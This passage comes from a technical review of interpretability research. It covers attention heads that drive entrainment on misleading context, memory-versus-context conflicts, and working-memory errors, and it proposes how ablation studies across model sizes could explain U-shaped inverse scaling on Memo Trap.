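Niu and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for entrainment in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each of the model's 1,024 heads an on-off switch and trained the switches to widen the gap between the right answer and the misleading word, with a penalty for each head turned off. For questions about capital cities, the method turned off 36 heads.

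On new prompts, this moved the misleading capital from an average rank of 38th to 1,290th among all possible next tokens. Its rank without the misleading context was 1,757th, so most of the context's effect was gone. The model's performance on other tasks fell by at most about 3%.

The switches widened the average gap between the right answer and the misleading capital from 7.69 to 13.20. Without the misleading context, the gap was only 10.76, so the switches did more than undo the distraction. This is unsurprising because the training rewarded widening the gap by any means, including promoting the right answer in general.

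The method picked a different set of heads for each type of fact, from 30 heads for countries' languages to 110 for companies' products. Niu and colleagues conclude that the heads are specific to the task, although the sets overlap somewhat. Liu and Chu used this overlap to look for heads that matter more generally. In each of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they selected the heads that the method turned off for at least half of 16 types of fact, which made up 2% to 4% of all heads. Turning these off reduced sentence-level entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11 on average, while turning off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Accuracy with a misleading context rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, so the heads contribute to errors, but turning them off recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the misleading context.

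### Remembered facts against the context

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested what models do when the prompt contradicts a fact they have learned. They told the models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for its capital. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, larger models more often gave the learned answer, "Warsaw". This preference appeared first for countries that are common in the training text and extended to rarer ones as models grew.

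They then estimated how much each attention head in Pythia 1.4B favoured one city over the other. Head 15.7 pushed towards the remembered capital and head 19.14 towards the city in the prompt. When they multiplied the value vectors of head 15.7 by −0.7, the model gave the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the remembered one 4%. The negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it, so the result shows that changing one head can control the answer, but not that the head's normal strength decides it. Pushing the model towards the remembered answer was harder.

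Better recall could partly explain what Kukreja and colleagues call filtering, since it would help the right answer eventually overtake the false one. But a mechanism that only promotes "Berlin" would not reduce the boost that "Munich" gets from the context. The fall in entrainment must therefore also have another cause, such as weaker copying or a head that lowers the false answer as well as promoting the right one.

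Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a related conflict between early and late layers. They gave models worked examples with wrong answers and read off a prediction after each layer. In the early layers, the predictions were similar whether the examples were right or wrong. After a critical layer, accuracy with wrong examples fell steadily. They traced part of this decline to "false induction heads", late heads that copy false answers from the examples. Ablating these heads reduced the decline. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition examples with answers that are off by one, and found two more groups of heads involved in handling false examples. Ablating only the copying heads may therefore leave other parts of the mechanism intact.

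The table shows which sizes each group compared and where it intervened on heads.

| Study | Behaviour compared across | Heads changed in |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia up to 2.8B, and GPT-2 | Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B, GPT-2 XL (1.5B) |
| Niu and colleagues | GPT-2 XL and Llama models up to 13B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Kukreja and colleagues | Cerebras-GPT from 111M to 13B, Pythia from 410M to 12B | None |
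| Liu and Chu | Four families from 0.5B to 72B | Three families at 7B to 9B |

None of these interventions covers a wide range of model sizes within one family. A small model that repeats false claims might have no memory head, a weak one, or a normal one that stronger copying heads outweigh. To find out which, researchers could repeat Yu and colleagues' experiment on the smaller Pythia models, which answer "London" more often.

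### Working memory in 15 models

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) applies the same interventions to 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The models perform the N-back task, a standard test of human memory, in which they read a series of letters and report whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. In 2-back, the last letter of "r, t, r" is a match. The last letter of "r, t, k, r" is a lure, because "r" appeared three places earlier instead of two. In 2-back, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures that were one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

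There are two possible causes. The model's attention might land on the wrong letter, or it might land on the right one while information about other letters interferes with the decision. Gong used activation patching to find the heads that matter most for the task, then tested how three interventions changed d′, which measures how well the model's responses separate matches from non-matches and is 0 at chance.

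| Intervention | Median change in d′ | Trend with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the ten most important heads' outputs with their averages | −0.93 | Costs less in larger models |
| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 | Not reported |
| Remove half the information about which letter appeared at every earlier position except the right one | +0.60 | Helps more in larger models |

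Gong concludes that interference causes most of the errors. In support of this, a simple classifier could almost always tell a match from a lure in 2-back using the models' internal activations. The models' own answers made little use of this information, ranking a match above a lure only 63% of the time.

The third intervention is weaker evidence than it looks. It blurs every letter except the right one, which marks the position the model should check. It would also help a model that was attending to a lure, because the lure's letter would be harder to read.

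### How much of the trend comes from size?

Ablating the ten heads lowered d′ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in the largest model tested, Qwen2.5 14B. The rank correlation between model size and the change in d′ was 0.74. Gong interprets this to mean that larger models spread the task over more heads. But ablating ten heads removes a fifth of the heads in Pythia 70M and only 1% of those in Pythia 6.9B. In the 70M model, ablating ten random heads from the same layers also lowered d′ by more than 1, so much of the drop there depends little on which heads are ablated.

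In the Pythia models, the number of heads seems to matter at least as much as the number of parameters. The 1B model has only 128 heads and had the largest median loss in the family, at 1.70. The 410M model has 384 heads and had a median loss of 1.18. Size may still have a separate effect, because the 1.4B model also has 384 heads but had a median loss of only 0.93. A fairer test would ablate the same share of heads in each model, or enough heads to remove a fixed part of its performance.

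The method may also be finding the wrong heads in the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B. When a model failed to report a match, its top heads' attention had missed the right letter in a median of only 7% to 16% of cases across all the models. In Qwen2.5 14B, the figure was 68% in 2-back and 51% in 3-back. Either it fails for a different reason, or it relies mainly on heads other than the ones Gong identified. For a similar reason, he warns that his account of individual heads may not apply to models larger than 14B.

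The gain from removing interference correlated less strongly with size, at 0.57, and it does not depend on picking the right heads. In 3-back, Pythia 160M has a d′ of 1.92 without any intervention, while the 6.9B model reaches only 1.26. With half the interfering information removed, the smaller model rises to 2.22 and the larger one to 2.73. The larger model therefore seems to have a better ability that interference hides. Such evidence could explain a decline with scale, since the same intervention reverses the ranking of two models from one suite. But the pattern does not hold in 2-back, where the 160M model gains more than the 6.9B model. With only one training run per size, the difference in 3-back could also be due to chance.

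### Rare skills that small models fail to keep

All these explanations assume that a model has learned both mechanisms and that one outweighs the other. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose instead that frequent training examples keep overwriting a rare skill in a small model. The model then fails because it never retains the skill, even if it has enough parameters to represent it.

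They first worked this out for a simple network that learns several tasks at once. Each task consists of features, and the value of learning a feature is

utility = how often the task appears × how much of the task the feature explains

A network with room for *N* features ends up with the *N* most useful ones. Suppose a common task makes up 92% of the data and a rare one 8%, the features of each task have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, and a feature's utility is its strength times its task's share of the data. The common task's features then have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.08. A network with room for three features learns only common-task features. A network with room for four also learns the rare task's best feature, instead of the common task's fourth. More training would not help the smaller network learn the rare task,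 because the three common-task features would still be more useful.

The same theory attributes the overwriting to the fact that training changes a network most where it still makes errors. A small network never finishes learning the common tasks, so they keep producing large updates, which undo whatever it learned from the last rare example. A larger network learns the common tasks well, so those updates become small and the rare skill can build up. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for many steps and then providing all the missed examples at once. Narrow networks learned something from each burst but lost it before the next, while wide ones kept enough to improve over time.

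They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with examples of two artificial tasks inserted at controlled rates. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, the clock-like arithmetic that Chughtai and colleagues also studied. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they also did well on unseen examples. When the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one per batch, the models learned the comparison task less well. The total number of examples was the same, so this is good evidence that forgetting between examples matters.

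The evidence from inside the models is less clear. Huang and colleagues selected neurons in the first MLP block that matter for the comparison task, then compared the direction in which ordinary text changed them with the direction that would improve the task. In the 1B model, the two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity near zero. In the 20M model, the similarity averaged 0.10 but varied widely from batch to batch. They describe this as interference in the smaller model. But a positive average means that ordinary text pushes the neurons slightly towards the task on average, so any overwriting must come from the variation between batches. Huang and colleagues also measured whole sets of neurons and did not trace a circuit for either task.

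The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, a news report on the study, suggests that including more examples of a rare task could be more efficient than building a larger model. The OLMo results support this for the two artificial tasks, since models of a given size learned these tasks better when the training data included more examples of them. Huang and colleagues did not test very large models or models trained far longer than usual for their size. They present their explanation as complementary to other explanations of why scale helps.

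Their theory predicts steady improvement with size, so it does not explain a decline on its own. It could explain one if the rare skill is an exception to a common pattern. A medium-sized model would learn the pattern and get the exceptions wrong, and only a larger one would retain both. The distractor-task hypothesis would then have a cause in the training data. Ablation could test whether the medium-sized model lacks the right mechanism or has it alongside a competing one. If it has both, ablating the mechanism that promotes the wrong answer should raise accuracy above chance. If it never retained the skill, the same ablation should raise accuracy only to chance.

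## What would a circuit explanation of U-shaped scaling have to show?

Ablation could also help explain why a failure fades in larger models. No known study has traced the circuits behind a full U-shaped curve over model size. The closest study, by Dahiya and Blondin, follows a failure on IOI through training. A study of model size would have to find the components that push towards the wrong answer, measure them in models on both sides of the curve's lowest point, and show that changes in them account for both the decline and the recovery.

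### Four explanations of recovery

In the Memo Trap example, "heavy" is the right ending and "fonder" is the memorised one. Suppose a middle-sized model has harmful components, which raise the score of "fonder", and perhaps suppressing components, which lower it. A larger model could come to prefer "heavy" in at least four ways:

- Weakening: the harmful components raise "fonder" less than their counterparts in the middle-sized model do.
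- Outweighing: the harmful components are as strong as before, or stronger, but the suppressing components have grown more.
- Replacement: the large model finds the answer through a different mechanism, and the old one no longer affects the output.
- Threshold: neither mechanism changes much. The two endings have nearly equal scores at every size, so a slight, gradual shift changes which one wins on many prompts.

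The table shows what each explanation predicts for the score, meaning the logit of "heavy" minus the logit of "fonder".

| Explanation | Components ablated | Small model | Middle model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening | Harmful | Little change | Large rise | Little change |
| Weakening | Suppressing | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Outweighing | Harmful | Small rise | Large rise | Large rise, though the answer was already right |
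| Outweighing | Suppressing | Little change | Small fall | Large fall that brings the error back |
| Replacement | Harmful | Little change | Large rise | Little change |
| Replacement | Suppressing | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Threshold | Harmful | Modest rise | Similar rise | Similar rise |
| Threshold | Suppressing | Modest fall | Similar fall | Similar fall |

Weakening and replacement predict the same results here. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to ablate the components that raise "heavy" in the large model. Under weakening, the middle-sized model should already have components that play the same roles and raise "heavy", but not by enough. Under replacement, its counterparts to those components should be missing or connected differently.

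The threshold explanation can be true alongside one of the others, because it concerns how much changes inside the model. A continuous score can test it. If the score goes from +0.1 to −0.1 and back, a circuit has little to explain, even if accuracy swings widely. A swing from +2 to −2 and back would mean that something substantial has changed.

These predictions assume that the two groups of components are independent, but they may not be. A copy-suppression head acts on a token that earlier layers were about to repeat, so ablating the harmful components could leave the head with nothing to suppress. The large model's score would then barely rise, making it look as if the harmful components had weakened when they had actually been outweighed. Researchers can check for this by ablating only the suppressing components, which should bring the error back only if they were counteracting the harmful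 ones.

The IOI results show that this check is demanding. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the main suppressing head's output in the mature models, the logit difference fell by 2.66 at 160M, 1.76 at 410M and 1.59 at 1B, but the correct name still had the higher logit on average. Researchers comparing model sizes would need to ablate every suppressing head before rejecting outweighing.

### A toy example of outweighing

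An invented example shows how two mechanisms that both grow smoothly can produce a U-shaped curve. Let *N* be a model's size relative to the smallest model in the series, and let its average score be

S(*N*) = 0.25*N* − *N*^0.5

The first term is the push from the suppressing components, and the second is the push from the harmful ones. Each time the model quadruples in size, the suppressing push quadruples and the harmful push doubles.

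| Size *N* | Suppressing push | Harmful push | Score | Score without harmful push | Score without suppressing push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 | +0.25 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | +4 | −4 |
| 64 | 16 | 8 | +8 | +16 | −8 |

The score falls until *N* = 4. The suppressing push then starts to grow faster than the harmful one, and the score returns to zero at *N* = 16. Neither mechanism changes abruptly. For a score *S*, the probability of the right option out of two is 1/(1 + e^−S), which goes from 32% to 27%, then 50%, then almost 100%. The harmful push is strongest in the largest model, which is the only one that favours the right answer.

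A score of 0 at *N* = 16 could come from 4 − 4 or from 0 − 0. Removing the harmful push would distinguish them, because the score would rise to 4 in the first case and stay at 0 in the second.

### Designing a study on Memo Trap

McKenzie and colleagues released 936 examples of Memo Trap and 1,428 of Pattern Match Suppression, in which a model has to break a repeating pattern. Pattern Match Suppression has single-symbol answers and a likely mechanism, induction heads. But its instruction to end "unexpectedly" is vague, and performance on it does not recover in PaLM. It is therefore better suited to studying the decline alone.

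Memo Trap does show a U-shaped curve in PaLM, although the recovery is small. McKenzie and colleagues saw a slight improvement at the largest sizes in OPT, a series of models from Meta, and none in the other series they tested. Researchers might find that a new series has no recovery to explain, so they should check the behaviour before looking for circuits. A study could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a continuous score, such as the log-probability of "heavy." minus that of "fonder.". Both endings include the full stop because a model could write "fonder" and then continue to a new ending. Also score both endings without the instruction, to see how strongly each model remembers the proverb.
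2. Measure the score in every available size and at many checkpoints. Continue only if it falls and recovers by more than separate training runs of one size usually differ.
3. Write two kinds of corrupted prompt. Changing the requested word to "fonder" helps to trace the instruction. Replacing the proverb with an unfamiliar sentence of the same length helps to trace the memory.
4. Find the components that matter at each size, with repeated extractions to measure noise. Keep those whose removal improves the answer, and group them by role.
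5. Fix the harmful and suppressing groups using one set of proverbs. Then ablate each group, and both together, on other proverbs, and compare the effects with those of random heads in the same layers.
6. Use the measured effects to predict the result in a size that played no part in the analysis.

The behavioural check is cheap. Michaelov and Bergen needed just under 42 hours on a single GPU for all their Pythia tests.

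Researchers can also compare two prompts in the same model. When Wei and colleagues put the same solved example before each Memo Trap prompt, PaLM 62B's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 69.7%. In an open model with a similar improvement, ablation could show whether the example weakens the push toward the wrong answer or strengthens the push against it. This would identify components to examine in the larger models, though it would not prove that greater size improves accuracy in the same way.

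Wei and colleagues warn against measuring the distractor task on its own, because the distractor and the true task may help each other as well as compete. For example, a head that copies words from the prompt could help a model both use the word "heavy" and recognise the proverb. A study should therefore report which components affect both following the instruction and recalling the memorised text, instead of assigning each component to only one of the two.

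### Predicting a held-out size

With enough candidate components, researchers can probably find some whose effects match a curve they have already seen, but predicting the result for a new model is harder. In the toy example, someone who measured both pushes at *N* = 1, 4 and 16 would predict a suppressing push of 16 and a harmful push of 8 at *N* = 64, for a score of +8. Someone with only the three total scores might fit a quadratic curve against log *N*, which gives +2.25. The example favors the first method because its pushes follow exact power laws, whereas Kukreja and colleagues found that entrainment fits such laws less well across the larger Cerebras-GPT models.

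The forecast should cover both pushes as well as the total. A correct total from two wrong components would be a coincidence.

A U-shape is also easy to find by chance when there are only a few model sizes. Four scores in random order would fall and then rise 25% of the time (6 of 24 possible orders). With eight sizes, this drops to 0.3%. Several training runs per size would help, but few suites provide them for large models.

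### Replacing the transplant test

The transplant test that Dahiya and Blondin used on IOI doesn't work between models of different sizes, because their token vectors usually differ in length. Even if the lengths matched, a transplanted head would read from the wrong directions and write to directions that later layers use differently, because each model learns its own directions for words and other features.

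Instead, researchers could adjust the strength of a role inside one model. In the toy example, reducing the largest model's suppressing push from 16 to 4, its value at *N* = 16, changes the score from +8 to −4, so the error returns. Researchers could also strengthen the suppressing heads in a middle-sized model, but a failure to fix the error would be weaker evidence against the explanation. The heads might not yet have learned where to attend, which is why amplifying the early IOI head barely helped.

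Researchers could also train a translation between two models' activations and use it to pass the large model's suppressing output into the smaller one. They would have to train the translation on ordinary text, because one trained on Memo Trap could itself learn to correct the answers.

Some model families offer a third possibility. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes four models of 2, 5, 9 and 120 billion parameters, in which each larger model starts from the trained parameters of the one before. If a head keeps its parameters during this growth, researchers could follow it from one size to the next and perhaps transplant it back. But each larger model also receives more training, so size and amount of training would change together. The three larger models are also mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, while the 2B model uses all of its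 parameters.

### Pythia stops before the recovery

Pythia probably ends before the recovery, and the usual estimate of training compute shows how large the gap is. As *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) sets out, each parameter requires about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

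For Pythia 12B, this gives 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion = 2.16 × 10²², or about 22 zettaFLOPs. DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, the most compute-intensive model in the original contest, took 563 zettaFLOPs, 26 times as much as Pythia 12B. PaLM 540B took about 2,530 zettaFLOPs, 117 times as much as Pythia 12B.

Pythia 12B would have needed about 4 trillion training tokens, 13 times as many as it had, just to match the compute of PaLM 62B, where accuracy on Memo Trap was lowest.

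### Which open models might reach it?

The table lists the largest model in each of several series, with PaLM for comparison. The compute figures are calculated with the formula above, except those for Delphi and PaLM.

| Series | Sizes | Training tokens of the largest | Compute of the largest (zettaFLOPs) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight, from 70M to 12B | 0.3 trillion | 22 | 25 |
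| Delphi | Many, up to 25B | 0.6 trillion | 100 | 24 |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | 5.5 trillion | 1,060 | 170 |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B | 6.1 trillion | 1,160 | 190 |
| Qwen3, up to 8B | 1.7B, 4B and 8B | 36 trillion | 1,700 | 4,500 |
| PaLM | 1B, 8B, 62B and 540B | 0.78 trillion | 2,530 | 1.4 |

Delphi is the closest successor to Pythia. *Meta Models* (2026) describes it as 88 training runs that share one recipe, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports that they draw on the same three collections of text. At each of several small compute budgets, the suite varies model size, so a larger model trains on fewer tokens. The suite also has three runs each at 1 and 10 zettaFLOPs and one at 100. Researchers could therefore compare models of different sizes at equal compute, as well as models trained with more compute. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model card from Marin, the project that built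 the suite, says that checkpoints from during training are public.

However, 81 of the 88 runs used at most 0.3 zettaFLOPs, about as much compute as PaLM 1B. The largest run used more than PaLM 8B but less than PaLM 62B. That might be enough to show the start of a recovery on Hindsight Neglect or Resisting Correction, where PaLM did worst at 8B, but probably not on Memo Trap.

Delphi is a good precedent for testing a held-out size. Marin reports that a forecast based on the smaller models and registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss. A study of circuits could register its predictions the same way. It would need to predict more than the loss, because performance on a particular task can get worse while the loss improves, as it did on IOI.

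OLMo 2, an open model series from the Allen Institute for AI introduced in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), extends to much higher training compute. *mSFT* (2026) gives 6.06 trillion tokens for the 32B model's main training stage, or about 1,160 zettaFLOPs. This is between the training compute of PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B, the range in which performance on Memo Trap started to recover.

Its checkpoints could also let researchers transplant attention heads between training stages of a large model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) lists checkpoints of the 7B model from 80 billion to 3,896 billion tokens, which is about 3 to 164 zettaFLOPs of training compute in a single run. If that model's Memo Trap score fell and recovered during training, researchers could copy heads from the later checkpoints into the earlier ones. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled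 checkpoints of the 1B, 7B and 13B models about every 20 billion tokens.

Olmo 3 comes in only two sizes, and the two models also differ in architecture and training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), each attention head in the 7B model has its own keys and values, while heads in the 32B model share them. The models were also trained with different batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. A difference between their circuits could come from the shared keys and values, which Venkatesh considers more important than size.

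Equal compute doesn't guarantee equal behaviour, either. OLMo 2 32B used nearly as much training compute as PaLM 540B, with about one seventeenth of the parameters and far more text per parameter. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates that even Qwen3 8B used more compute than OLMo 2 32B. If recovery depends on having enough parameters to retain rare exceptions, as Huang and colleagues' theory would suggest, training a small model for longer may never produce it.

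### Changes in the training data

In OLMo 2, the larger models also train on more text. The 7B model trains on 3.9 trillion tokens in its main stage, and the 32B model trains on 6.06 trillion. Researchers can partly control for this by comparing checkpoints at the same token count, but they would then be comparing the finished 7B model with an unfinished 32B one.

The Prize datasets have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on the test questions or on discussions of them. Larger models are more likely to memorize such text, which could produce a recovery unrelated to ignoring distractors. Researchers should write new prompts and, where the training text is public, search it for the old ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that all the data used to train its models is open to inspection, although the release has only two final models.

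Researchers could test how much the type of training text matters by holding model size constant and changing the data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* does this with two 7B models from the LLM360 project: Amber, trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, trained mainly on code. If the Memo Trap circuit differed as much between these two as between two sizes of OLMo 2, the difference between sizes would be weak evidence for an effect of scale.

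Newer examples of inverse scaling raise similar difficulties. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* found 115 problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. But it selected these problems because larger models did worse on them, so the gap is partly due to selection. The models it tested include Llama models from 1B to 405B, which also differ in training data. *UberWeb* lists 9 trillion tokens for a 1B Llama model and 15 trillion for an 8B one.

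### Post-training

Most models that people use have been post-trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This can change performance on the tasks in question. McKenzie and colleagues found that inverse scaling on Resisting Correction was stronger in two post-trained model series. On Pattern Match Suppression, though, the only larger models with any correct answers were two versions of GPT-4 and a series of GPT-3 models with extra fine-tuning. If the small models in a comparison are base models and the largest is a chatbot, the curve could turn upwards because of post-training alone.

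Researchers could use OLMo 2 to separate the two effects. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four sizes, each in at least four versions: the base model, one fine-tuned on example answers, one further trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and the final model. Researchers could compare the base models across all four sizes, then follow each size through its later versions. If a recovery appears only after post-training, they would have to explain what that training changed. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with checkpoints from every major stage, but the model comes in one size, so it can help only with the second comparison.

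Post-training also differs between OLMo 2 sizes. *mSFT* reports that the 32B model was trained on a newer set of example answers than the 7B and 13B models, and with a different reinforcement learning method. The base models differ too. After the main training stage, the 7B model went through three further runs of 50 billion tokens each, and its developers averaged the resulting parameters. The 13B model's further runs totaled 600 billion tokens. Heads in these averaged models did not develop in any single run, so the last checkpoint before this stage is a safer choice. For the 7B model, that is step 928,646, one of the checkpoints that *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used.

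### The cost of finding circuits

Finding complete circuits in models this large would take a lot of computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues spent an average of about 10 GPU-hours on each copying circuit, in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. ACDC tests one edge at a time, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Pythia 12B has 3.6 times as many heads and MLP blocks as Pythia 1.4B, so it has about 13 times as many edges, and each test takes nearly nine times as much computation. Finding one circuit would therefore take around 110 times as much computation, or about 1,100 GPU-hours if a circuit in the 1.4B model takes 10. Three repeats would take 3,300 GPU-hours.

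EAP-IG avoids most of this increase, but its circuits may be less accurate. It would also take less compute to extract complete circuits from the smaller models and test only the corresponding head roles in the largest ones. That could distinguish weakening from outweighing. It would be least reliable for detecting replacement, because circuits from the smaller models would not include the head roles of a mechanism that exists only in the largest ones.
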